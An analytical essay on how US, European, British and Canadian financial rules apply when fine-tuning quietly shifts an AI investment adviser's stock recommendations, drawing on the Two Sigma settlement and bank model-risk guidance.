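American firms may generally rely on what clients tell them, though FINRA makes an exception when there are red flags, such as confusing questions or signs that the information is wrong. The SEC would not fault an adviser whose client had misled it about her finances. These protections cover mistakes in the client's answers, but not a model that gives almost no weight to a correct income figure.

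If Tarn Hill's file contains only the questionnaire, the recommendation and the model's reasons, then March's file and April's will look alike except for the percentage. The reasons may even improve as the advice becomes less personal. Ross and Lo used models from two other companies to compare GPT-5.4's explanations for 100 clients, with and without web search. The judges found the explanations with search deeper in 83% of comparisons and more specific in 72%. Yet search raised the average overlap between different clients' portfolios from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. Someone reading the files one at a time would probably have rated the more uniform advice higher.

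ESMA expects European firms to record the client's answers, how the firm interpreted her information to define her risk profile, which investments fit that profile, and why. The records should also make it possible to detect mis-selling. In the United States, SEC staff acknowledge that no rule requires a firm to document its comparison of alternatives, but they warn that a firm may find it difficult to demonstrate compliance without such a record. FINRA says that documenting an unsuitable recommendation does not make it suitable.

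Tarn Hill's file would benefit most from a limit calculated from the client's finances without using the model. For the client who can accept a 22% loss, that limit would be the 55% worked out above. A reviewer who sees a recommendation of 57% beside a maximum of 55% in April will notice the problem even if nobody has told her that the model changed.

### An adviser that has become too cautious

A fine-tune can also make an adviser too cautious, as it did in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment. Suppose Tarn Hill's next version recommends 39% to the client who used to get 52%. If every recommendation fell by the same 13 points, 65% of moderate clients would get less than the band's 40% minimum, and a firm that checked only for excessive risk would flag none of them.

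The changed advice would cost the client money, but the loss would build slowly. This example uses the old version's forecast that stocks will beat cash by 4% a year, and assumes that cash and the rest of the portfolio earn 3%. The expected return is then 5.08% a year with 52% in stocks and 4.56% with 39%. At those rates, $100,000 would grow over 20 years to about $269,000 with the higher stock allocation and $244,000 with the lower one.

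The wording of the rules covers advice that is too cautious, because advice has to serve the client's objectives and a portfolio can be too safe to reach them. ESMA applies the suitability requirement to every recommendation, including a recommendation not to buy. The SEC says that an adviser cannot satisfy its duty by picking the cheapest product without further analysis, and the same reasoning should apply to picking the safest. The UK's Consumer Duty also suggests that overly cautious advice can fall short, because it requires firms to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives.

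In practice, the rules put more pressure on firms to avoid excessive risk than excessive caution. The SEC asks for heightened scrutiny of risky products, and its staff tell firms to look for less risky alternatives. Neither tells firms to look for higher returns when the advice is very safe. Clients are also less likely to complain about overly cautious advice. They have no obvious moment to ask why they gained less than they might have over 20 years, as they would after losing a quarter of their savings in a crash.

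A cautious model may also decline to advise at all. FINRA treats an explicit recommendation to hold as a recommendation, but not a broker's silence, so the suitability test might not apply to a broker whose tool had merely stopped making suggestions. Tarn Hill would have less freedom to stop advising, because the SEC expects relatively extensive advice and monitoring from an adviser that has a continuing relationship with a client and charges a regular fee based on her assets. But SEC staff say that a firm should generally decline to advise when it lacks enough information about the investor.

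Tolerance and capacity are both upper limits, so to show that 39% is too low, the firm also needs to know the return the client's goal requires. If her retirement plan requires 5% a year, then on the same assumptions she needs at least 50% in stocks, because the 3% return from cash plus half of the 4% premium is 5%. Together with her loss limit, this leaves a range of 50–55%, a quarter as wide as Tarn Hill's band. The original 52% is inside this range, while 39%, 57% and 65% are outside it.

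## Controlling and recording changes to the model

An examiner who can't prove that 57% was wrong for a particular client can still ask how Tarn Hill controls changes to its model. The main American rule on this is Rule 206(4)-7 under the Advisers Act, usually called the compliance rule. It requires a registered adviser to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act before giving clients investment advice. The adviser must also review those policies at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them.

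The rule dates from December 2003, when the SEC was investigating a wave of trading abuses at mutual funds. The release that adopted it, *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, explains that inadequate policies are a violation even if the firm has broken no other rule. The SEC wanted to be able to act before a weak control harmed anyone.

### Who may change the model, and what the firm keeps

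The compliance rule does not mention models. The SEC declined to list what every firm's policies must contain because advisers differ too much. Instead, it told each firm to identify the risks in its own operations and write policies to address them. The policies should prevent violations, detect any that occur and correct them promptly. Where relevant, they should at least cover how the firm manages portfolios and whether those portfolios are consistent with clients' objectives. At Tarn Hill, the model does most of the work of managing portfolios and keeping them consistent with those objectives, so policies that left out changes to the model would seem inadequate.

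Under the SEC's release, the chief compliance officer needs enough seniority to compel others at the firm to follow the policies. At Tarn Hill, that should include the power to stop a new version of the model from going live. She has to know the Advisers Act, but the SEC does not require her to know machine learning. She probably couldn't tell from a training log whether a fine-tune will affect the advice, but she can read the results of a test panel. A sensible policy would let only named engineers change the live model, and would require approval from someone who did not make the change and has seen what the old and new versions recommend to the same clients. The SEC expects simpler policies from smaller firms, but a firm with five employees can now run a model that advises thousands of people.

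The rule on records is less helpful. Under eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, a firm must keep its written communications about recommendations, a memorandum of each order to buy or sell, and its compliance policies, mostly for five years. Chat transcripts are presumably written communications, so March's 52% and April's 65% should both be on file. But the main provisions on what to keep do not mention model versions, training examples, system prompts or logs of changes. Tarn Hill could keep every record listed there, delete the old model, and be unable to work out which version gave which advice. The memorandum of an order must identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade, but when a model recommended it, a version number would be more useful than a name. The firm must also protect its electronic records from alteration, but this does not protect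 the model that produces the advice. ESMA's guidelines are clearer, since they direct European firms to keep records of changes to their algorithms.

An annual review may come too late for a model that changes every month. The SEC advises firms to consider extra reviews after significant compliance events or changes in business arrangements. A switch to a new model supplier might prompt one, but few people would order one because an adviser had become friendlier. A more promising footnote in the 2003 release recommends tests that "analyze information over time in order to identify unusual patterns", such as how often portfolio managers trade or how similar accounts perform. A firm could also track the average share of stocks recommended to moderate clients each month. According to the SEC's *Examiner Oversight of "Annual" Reviews Conducted by Advisers and Funds*, examiners judging a firm's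 annual review consider whether it leaves the firm with policies that prevent, find and promptly correct problems.

Many automated advisers fell short of this even when their rules were fixed. The SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reports that nearly all the robo-advisers examined received a deficiency letter, which lists faults for the firm to correct. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021), faults in compliance programmes were among the most common. *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*, by the compliance vendor CSS, notes that many of the firms had no policy for checking whether their algorithms performed as intended.

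### Two Sigma's parameters

The closest precedent for a quiet change to a model involves Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion. The firm trades for its clients using models that forecast securities prices. In January 2025, the SEC announced a settlement with two of the firm's companies over model weaknesses that the firm had known about for years (SEC, 2025).

Each of Two Sigma's models had code and parameters, which are numbers that the code reads when it runs. Suppose the code makes a forecast by multiplying one signal by *a* and another by *b*, then adding the results. Changing *a* from 0.5 to zero removes the first signal from the forecast without changing the code. Two Sigma locked its models' code but kept some models' parameters in a database that many employees could write to. Staff warned about this in March 2019. The firm took four years to deal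 with the problem, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

Between November 2021 and August 2023 one modeller, Jian Wu, used that access to alter at least fourteen live models. Two Sigma required each new model to add forecasts that its existing models did not provide. The SEC alleges in a civil complaint, described in its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), that Wu presented his models as unique while his changes made them effectively replicate other models' forecasts.

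A copied forecast does harm because the firm treats it as a second opinion. Suppose a firm averages two forecasts whose errors are independent and equally large. The average has a typical error about 29% smaller than either forecast alone. If the second forecast is secretly a copy of the first, averaging does not reduce the error, but the firm still trades with the confidence that two opinions would justify. Two Sigma used Wu's models more because it believed they were different, and its trades departed from its intended strategies in amount, concentration and frequency. Much as at Tarn Hill, the portfolios changed without any change in the clients.

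In 2022 Two Sigma added a ticket system that recorded changes to parameters, but nobody reviewed the changes. Stempel reported for Reuters that employees noticed the problem in 2023, when forecasts from Wu's models correlated more closely with those of other models than expected. A log of changes is useful for working out what happened, but it did not alert Two Sigma to this problem.

Some funds gained over $400 million from the altered models, while others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule. The SEC brought the case even though the clients as a group had come out ahead. If stocks rise in the year after Tarn Hill's fine-tune, most clients who hold 65% in stocks will be richer than they would have been with 52%. Their gains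 would not make up for the losses of a client who had to sell in a bad month, or show that the firm had adequate controls.

### The grounds of the case

The SEC relied first on the duty of care, because Two Sigma knew of a weakness that could hurt its clients' returns and did not reasonably address it. The order's wording resembles another footnote in the 2003 release, under which an adviser must protect clients from the risk that it becomes unable to serve them, for instance after a natural disaster or the owner's death. That footnote concerned firms that stop working, whereas Two Sigma's models kept working but differently, which is closer to what happens when a language model's attitude to risk shifts.

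The second ground was the compliance rule, because the firm had no adequate written policies to deal with the weakness. This ground would apply most easily to Tarn Hill, since it doesn't require a dishonest employee or an injured client.

The SEC also charged Two Sigma with failing to supervise the modeller. The Advisers Act allows the agency to penalise a firm that did not reasonably supervise someone under its control who broke the law. Tarn Hill's engineers broke no law by making an adviser friendlier, so there is probably nobody the firm could be charged with failing to supervise. The Act's definition of a "supervised person" includes anyone who gives investment advice on the firm's behalf and under its control. The AI adviser largely fits that description, but it is not a person.

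No court has tested this reasoning, because Two Sigma settled. The case against Wu himself differs because it alleges fraud. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, a September 2025 announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The SEC sued him the same day. Prosecutors allege that Wu changed parameters after the firm had approved his models, and that he had tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made more changes to hide the earlier ones. Prosecutors put his inflated pay at about $23 million. He was a fugitive at the time of the announcement.

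These are allegations, and Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If that is true, it may help him, but it makes the firm's position worse. The compliance rule requires a firm to implement its policies as well as write them, and a firm has not implemented an approval step that its researchers routinely skip.

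### How far the precedent reaches

Tarn Hill's adviser has more settings that can change its behaviour than Two Sigma's split between code and parameters might suggest. The model's weights are parameters in the ordinary sense, and so are the numbers in an adapter or a steering vector. A system prompt is text, but it works like a parameter because it changes what the model recommends without changing the firm's software. A firm that reviews every line of its code but lets a product manager edit the prompt in a web form has nearly the same weakness as Two Sigma. If the firm requests its model by a name ending in "latest", the supplier can also change the adviser without access to the firm's systems.

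The comparison is weaker on permission, because Wu's changes were unauthorised, whereas Tarn Hill had asked for its fine-tune. Tighter access to the database might well have prevented Wu's changes, but it would not have prevented the fine-tune. A ticket that gave the purpose as "warmer tone" would have been accurate, and a reviewer who approved the change on that description would have made the same mistake as the engineers. Approval has to depend on what the model recommends after the change, because the stated purpose does not reveal side effects.

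Tarn Hill's best defence is that nobody there had recognised the risk. Announcing the Two Sigma settlement, the SEC's acting head of enforcement, Sanjay Wadhwa, said that an adviser that identifies material vulnerabilities must address them "promptly and fully" (InvestmentNews). He added that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". Tarn Hill had not identified a vulnerability or ignored a warning from its own staff.

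But under the compliance rule, firms are expected to look for risks, and Ouyang and colleagues published their experiment with ethical training in 2024. A firm that fine-tunes an adviser in late 2026 therefore can't claim that this risk was unknowable, even if it didn't know about it. Once someone runs the test panel and sees the 13-point rise, Tarn Hill can't claim ignorance either, as Two Sigma couldn't after March 2019, and each week of delay makes its position worse.

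A firm that never tests its model for shifts in attitude to risk can't be accused of ignoring the results, which seems to reward it for not testing. Not testing may give the firm some protection under the duty of care, since the SEC's case against Two Sigma relied heavily on what Two Sigma knew. It gives much less protection under the compliance rule, because policies that could never detect a shift are themselves deficient.

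Two Sigma also had intended strategies against which its trades could be compared, so the SEC could say that the altered models led to investment decisions the firm would not otherwise have made. At Tarn Hill, the only evidence of what the firm would otherwise have recommended is the old version of the model or a record of its answers. If the firm has kept neither, both Tarn Hill and an examiner will struggle to show whether the advice changed.

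The SEC might not bring a case like Two Sigma today. It announced that settlement on 16 January 2025, four days before a new administration took office. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency's approach under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, as "quality over quantity" and back to basics. The suit against Wu, filed under Atkins, fits that approach because it alleges deliberate fraud and a large loss. An accidental shift that has not yet cost anyone money looks like a lower priority. But the rule is still in force, and an examiner can cite a weak control in a deficiency letter without an enforcement case. A bank would also have to answer to its own supervisors under their guidance on model risk.

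### Ten updates of 1.3 points

Suppose Tarn Hill responds with a policy requiring a full review of any update that moves the recommended share of stocks for its moderate clients more than 2 percentage points from the previous version's. Smaller changes need only a second engineer's approval. Two Sigma also had a lighter procedure for small changes. The idea is reasonable, because a firm that fully reviewed even trivial changes, such as corrected typos, would soon stop taking reviews seriously.

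The firm then makes ten updates over a year, and each raises the share by 1.3 points.

| Version | Share of stocks | Change from the previous version | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 53.3% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Update 2 | 54.6% | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Update 5 | 58.5% | 1.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Update 10 | 65.0% | 1.3 points | 13.0 points |

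All ten updates pass under the policy, yet the client ends up with the same 65% that the single fine-tune would have given her. The updates could also come from different groups. If the product team edited the prompt four times, the engineers retrained the model three times and the supplier updated it three times, each would have made only small changes. A year-end review would take place only after the tenth update.

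Ten updates could easily have a common cause that pushes the advice in the same direction each time. If the firm keeps choosing the version that clients rate as more encouraging, and encouraging versions tend to be more optimistic about stocks, then every update will push the same way. Even if each update were equally likely to raise or lower the share by 1.3 points, the total change after ten would have a standard deviation of 1.3 × √10, or about 4.1 points, which is much less than 13 but still twice the limit.

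Small steps are also harder to measure. By the panel-size formula, Tarn Hill needs about 464 clients to detect a shift of 1.3 points, compared with 197 for a shift of 2 points. If the adviser recommends stock percentages only in multiples of five, an average rise of 1.3 points could mean that it told 26% of clients to hold 5 points more in stocks and gave the rest the same advice as before.

The firm can fix this by comparing every new version with a fixed baseline, the last version that went through a full review. Update 2 then exceeds the limit because it is 2.6 points above the original. The firm has to make a decision when the client's share is 54.6%, and it can detect the accumulated shift with only about 116 clients if their differences vary as much as before. It should also keep comparing each version with the previous one to see which update caused the change.

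Tarn Hill's band of 40–60%, another fixed standard, would also have revealed the rise, but less clearly. If recommendations were spread evenly over the band at the start, two updates would put 13% of moderate clients above it and ten would put 65% above it. A firm that counted only the new breaches from each update would see 6.5% of moderate clients each time and might come to treat that as normal.

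Another weakness of the lighter procedure is that someone has to decide which changes are small. The size of the edit is a bad guide, as the single added line in Bakshi and colleagues' test showed. Tarn Hill should therefore run the panel on every change and use the result to decide how much review the change needs. The panel is cheap enough that the firm has little reason to skip it.

The baseline needs its own controls. Tarn Hill should save the old version's answers as well as the model, because a supplier may withdraw the model. Saved answers remain comparable only if the adviser gets the same information each time, so the firm should run the panel with web search turned off or with a fixed set of news. The firm will sometimes have a good reason to change the baseline, for instance after deliberately lowering its forecast for stocks. It should fully review each such change and explain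 it in writing, because an engineer who could reset the baseline after every update would only be comparing each version with the last. The engineers who change the model should not be able to edit the saved answers, because that access would recreate the weakness in Two Sigma's database.

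## Validating the changed model under bank model-risk guidance

From 2011 until April 2026, the main official guidance for American banks on checking their models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It is usually called SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. Much of it concerns validation, in which people independent of a model's builders check the model.

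SR 11-7 applied to national banks, state banks in the Federal Reserve System and bank holding companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal banking agency, adopted it in 2017 but did not expect it to matter for most banks with less than $1 billion in assets. It never applied to SEC-registered advisers like Tarn Hill, but many such advisers used it anyway because the SEC's compliance rule does not explain how to check a model. The agencies have since replaced it with guidance that leaves out language models, but Tarn Hill's compliance officer could still use the old guidance to check the friendlier version of its AI adviser. Only some of its tests would reveal the move from 52% to 65% in stocks.

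### What SR 11-7 asks for

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to "process input data into quantitative estimates". The inputs can be qualitative, so a client's description of her worries would qualify, and the agencies list managing client assets among the uses of models. The recommended share of a portfolio to hold in stocks is a number, but it is less clearly an estimate, because no later measurement could reveal the share that was truly right for the client. An adviser that gave advice only in words, without numbers, would probably fall outside the definition, though the agencies say in a footnote that banks should rigorously control such methods too.

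Validation has three elements:

1. Conceptual soundness. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and test how its output responds to small changes.
2. Ongoing monitoring. They check that the model still works as intended once it is in use. This includes verifying its code and data, and benchmarking, which means comparing its output with that of another model or data source.
3. Outcomes analysis. They compare the model's output with what actually happened. The best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

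All three depend on what the agencies call "effective challenge", or critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed. These people need incentives, competence and influence, a combination that may be hard to find in one person at Tarn Hill. The engineers understand the model but want their work released. The compliance officer can stop a release but may not know what to test, while an outside consultant may have the knowledge but lack the authority. The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that people who use a model seldom challenge results that benefit them. Tarn Hill's product team wanted fewer complaints about curt replies, so it has little reason to object to an adviser that clients like.

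### Whether the change needs validation

SR 11-7 tells banks to validate material changes to their models. Another passage refers more narrowly to material changes in "model structure or technique", which banks should validate before they put the new version into use. Tarn Hill's fine-tune changed the model's weights but not its structure or its technique for producing a recommendation. An engineer who read only the narrower passage could conclude in good faith that the friendlier version needed no validation. The broader wording covers the fine-tune if its effect is material, but nobody knows the effect until someone has compared the two versions' advice, so the new version could go into use before a validator has tested it.

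The change may also be more material to the clients than to the bank. Under SR 11-7, banks should do the most rigorous work where a model's failure would particularly harm their own financial condition. Suppose moderate clients have $400 million with Tarn Hill and pay a yearly fee of 0.25%, and the fine-tune moves another $52 million of their money into stocks. If stocks then fall by 40%, the clients lose $20.8 million more than they would have under the old advice, and that extra loss reduces Tarn Hill's fees by $52,000 a year. A large bank that owned Tarn Hill could reasonably rank the adviser among its least material models if it counted only its own losses. The guidance also covers damage to the bank's reputation, which would raise the ranking but is hard to quantify in advance.

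### The tests, one by one

Suppose the compliance officer orders a validation anyway. The results below are invented, apart from those that follow from Tarn Hill's earlier figures.

| Test | What the validator does | Does it reveal the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of design and data | Reads the training examples, all of them polite replies to clients | No |
| Accuracy | Asks each version 500 questions about fees, taxes and funds; the old one gets 91% right and the new one 92% | No |
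| Sensitivity to inputs | Raises a client's risk rating by one point; both versions add 6 points of stocks | Only if the validator also compares the starting points |
| Process verification | Confirms that authorised staff made the change and that the log is complete | No |
| Benchmarking against outsiders | Compares 65% with other firms' portfolios and other models' advice | Probably not |
| Benchmarking against the old version | Gives both versions the same clients | Yes |
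| Stress test | Applies a 40% fall in stocks to both versions' portfolios | Yes |
| Review of overrides | Counts how often the firm changes the model's recommendation | Yes, if the firm counts automatic cuts |
| Back-testing | Compares forecasts and portfolios with later returns | Not within a client's lifetime |

The accuracy test misses the change because it measures knowledge. A model can answer every question about index funds correctly and still recommend either 52% or 65%. The sensitivity test concerns the client's attitude to risk, but it measures how steeply the recommendation rises, not where it starts. If the old version goes from 52% to 58% and the new one from 65% to 71%, both rise by six percentage points, so the test shows no difference.

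Sensitivity analysis under SR 11-7 is much more useful if the validator treats the fine-tune itself as the small change being tested. The agencies recommend checking the effect of small changes in "inputs and parameter values", and they treat an unexpectedly large change in output as a possible sign of instability. They probably had in mind models with a few coefficients that a validator could adjust by hand, but a fine-tune also changes parameter values, and this one was supposed to affect only the tone. On this reading, the 13-point rise is the kind of result the test is meant to find.

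The result of benchmarking depends on which benchmark the validator chooses. On Schwab's scale, 65% is an ordinary portfolio for "Moderate Growth", and GPT-5.2 recommended about the same share on average in Choukhmane and colleagues' tests. A validator who used only these comparisons might conclude that the new version was closer to the market than the old one. SR 11-7 also allows internal benchmarks, and the obvious one is the old version, which Tarn Hill's test panel uses for comparison. Under the guidance, the validator should investigate any discrepancy, but a difference does not prove the model wrong, so the validator would still have to check the 65% against the suitability rules.

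The stress test shows the same shift as a larger loss in a bad year, 26% instead of about 21%. The new version fails for the client who said she could accept losing 22%. SR 11-7 recommends testing models under extreme conditions. A validator could easily satisfy this by checking that the adviser still answers sensibly when a client asks about a crash, but the useful test is to apply the crash to the portfolio.

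An override occurs when someone ignores, alters or reverses a model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC say a high rate of overrides is often a sign that a model needs revision. Software that capped moderate clients at 60% stocks would change none of the old version's recommendations and 65% of the new one's. If a firm counted those changes as overrides, the increase would be hard to miss. But the guidance describes overrides as decisions based on expert judgement, so the firm might not count an automatic cap as one. In that case, it would fail to record the clearest warning that the new version needs revision.

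### Waiting for returns

Outcomes analysis works well for a model that predicts which borrowers will default, because a bank with thousands of loans soon finds out. It works badly for an adviser whose forecast concerns the stock market, which produces only one return a year. Suppose the fine-tune made the adviser more optimistic, so that it now expects stocks to beat cash by 5% a year when the true figure is 4%. The formula for the size of the test panel also gives the number of years of returns needed to detect the error:

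years = ((1.96 + 0.84) × volatility / error)²

If stock volatility is 16%, a validator would need about 2,000 years of data to detect an error of one percentage point in the expected stock return. Showing that the riskier portfolio earns more on average would take less time, about 125 years. The portfolio with 65% in stocks beats the one with 52% by 13% of whatever stocks earn above cash, so the validator only has to detect a 4% premium. That result would still not show that the extra risk was suitable for any client.

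Using old returns instead does not help much. Back-testing requires a period that played no part in building the model, but a language model's training data includes accounts of past crashes and recoveries. The model may do well on 2008 because that data describes what happened that year. Only returns from after its training data ends are a fair test, and these usually cover a few months or a couple of years.

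SR 11-7 includes a test for changed models called parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the old and new versions' forecasts with what actually happened. If the new version does not outperform the old one, the agencies say it will probably need more work before it replaces the old one. Applied to portfolios, this test would favour the version that holds more stocks. With an equity premium of 4%, a volatility of 16% and normally distributed returns, stocks beat cash in about 60% of years, and in those years the portfolio with 65% in stocks outperforms the one with 52%. The friendlier version would therefore pass a one-year test about three times in five for a reason unrelated to its quality. A new version that had become too cautious would fail about three times in five.

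The Federal Reserve and OCC called validation an important check in calm periods, when estimates of risk "can become overly optimistic", and they suggested early-warning measures for models with long horizons. For an investment adviser, the recommended share of stocks would be a suitable measure because it is available on the first day. Comparing the old and new versions in parallel is therefore sound, as long as the validator compares their recommendations rather than the investment results.

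### When a supplier made the change

If the shift came from a vendor's update, the validator has less material to review, but SR 11-7 applies the same principles to vendor models as to a bank's own. Banks should require evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the product, and expect the vendor to monitor it and disclose the results. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank has to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

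A specialist firm that sells one credit model to many banks can meet these demands. The supplier of a general-purpose language model may have tested thousands of behaviours without checking what stock allocation the model recommends to a 45-year-old, so its results could be accurate but irrelevant to Tarn Hill. The instruction to benchmark is more useful, because a firm can run its test panel on a model it cannot inspect.

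SR 11-7 has other provisions that would suit language models. It says banks should document and justify how they customise a vendor's product, which for Tarn Hill would mean the system prompt as well as the fine-tune. They should also have a plan in case the vendor stops offering the model, and their inventory should list recently retired models as well as current ones. An examiner could see from the inventory that there had been an earlier model, but the inventory would not preserve that model or its answers.

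### The revised guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's text keeps the old title, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, but is much shorter. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
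|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method | A "complex" quantitative method, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Main audience | All banks under the two agencies, with less expected of small ones | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
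| Changes to a model | Validate if material | One factor in the timing and nature of validation |
| Old version against new | Parallel outcomes analysis | No specific test |
| Inventory | Includes recently retired models | Models in development or in use |
| Loss of a vendor's model | Have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

SR 26-2 may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do unusual business. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, including language models, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls these systems need.

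This division can separate parts of the same adviser. Suppose a bank uses a language model to turn a client's answers into a level of risk aversion, then passes that number to a conventional program that calculates the portfolio. SR 26-2 covers the program, which is a financial model, but not the language model, even though a change in the language model could move the client from 52% to 65% without any error in the program. A robo-adviser that only adds up questionnaire points and looks up a portfolio may also be outside the guidance, unless its rules are based on enough financial theory.

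SR 26-2 is also weaker than its predecessor for the models it does cover. The agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning the formal objections that examiners raise with a bank. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who disliked how a bank had updated its adviser would therefore need to identify a broken law or a danger to the bank, and could not simply cite a missing validation. The definition of model risk now refers to adverse "financial" consequences, and a model's importance under the guidance depends largely on its effect on the bank's decisions and exposures. These provisions make it even easier to give a low rank to a model whose mistakes cost only the clients money.

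In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future", covering in particular banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether this request, a call for comments that often comes before new guidance, has appeared. In the background to its next document on the subject, in November, the OCC cited the April guidance and an executive order but no request for information.

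### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's November document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54, covers much of what the April guidance left out. An executive order published in October 2026 introduced "super intelligence" (SI) as the term for what US law had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary chatbots. In *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters that the OCC considers the bulletin the first guidance of its kind. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

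The framework gives examiners 16 subjects to consider, from privacy to internal audit, but sets no requirements for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. They may do so anyway, since Schroeder notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

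Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, an adviser that places trades for clients deserves close attention however simple it is. The OCC does not name investment advice in its list of uses, but the list is only illustrative.

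Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, goes through the subjects in turn. Several bear on a changed adviser:

- Material changes. A bank may reassess the risk of a use when a material change occurs, and may document again what the system is and is not designed to do. The factors include the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed.
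- Models that a supplier keeps updating. Some principles of model risk management may still be useful, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the model changes, how much its answers vary and how far the bank depends on others for it.
- Testing. How thorough, frequent and independent the tests are may depend on how material the use is.
- Monitoring. Measures and thresholds may reflect how much the system's answers normally vary, and may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

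The attention to customers is an improvement. Under SR 11-7, a bank could have ranked an adviser like Tarn Hill's mainly by what its failure would cost the bank. An examiner who follows the November framework has a reason to ask about the $20.8 million clients might lose. The point about normal variation also fits language models better than anything in SR 11-7, because a bank has to know how much its adviser's recommendations vary by chance before it can interpret a 2-point change.

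The framework is less helpful on how to recognise a material change. If a national bank ran Tarn Hill's adviser itself and recorded the fine-tune as a change of tone, it could conclude that nothing material had changed and that no reassessment was due. The examiner would see an accurate record and a plausible decision. She could still ask to see recommendations for the same clients before and after the fine-tune, but only if she thought to. Almost every sentence in the framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, so a bank that had never made that comparison would not have violated it.

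### State, British and Canadian supervisors

State regulators had moved earlier, on 16 September 2026, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, released an AI framework to help examiners at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Most of these banks are far too small for SR 26-2. The state framework also includes generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). A small state bank may therefore face more specific questions about its AI adviser than a national bank with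 $100 billion in assets would under SR 26-2.

Britain and Canada chose broader definitions of a model instead of excluding a technology. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, so an AI adviser that wrote only prose could qualify. But it applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out most small banks and ordinary advisory firms.

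Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, so a Canadian bank that used Tarn Hill's model could not argue that the guideline doesn't cover language models.

SS1/23 and E-23 also differ from SR 26-2 on what happens after a model changes. SS1/23 calls for banks to revalidate their models regularly, whether or not anyone has reported a change, and to revalidate important models more often and more thoroughly. This would eventually give a validator the chance to notice an update that the supplier had not announced. E-23 calls for an independent review whenever a bank introduces or modifies a model, with the depth depending on the model's risk rating. Tarn Hill's fine-tune would count as a modification, so the Canadian approach would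 come closer to catching it before release. But because neither text has a test for how much risk a model recommends, a validator in either country could still run the accuracy tests, find nothing wrong and approve the 65%.

### The argument over leaving generative AI out

The agencies' reason for the exclusion is that the technology is changing quickly. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, and detailed instructions for language models would have been out of date much sooner. Robinhood opened accounts to its customers' own AI agents less than six weeks after the agencies published SR 26-2. Premature guidance can also do harm. If it required a bank to back-test its adviser against market returns, the bank would spend money on a test that can't work, and might then treat the result as proof that the adviser was sound.

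Some people close to bank supervision also doubt that new rules are needed. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use on AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). An adviser that decides how people invest their savings is hard to call low-risk, at least from the client's point of view.

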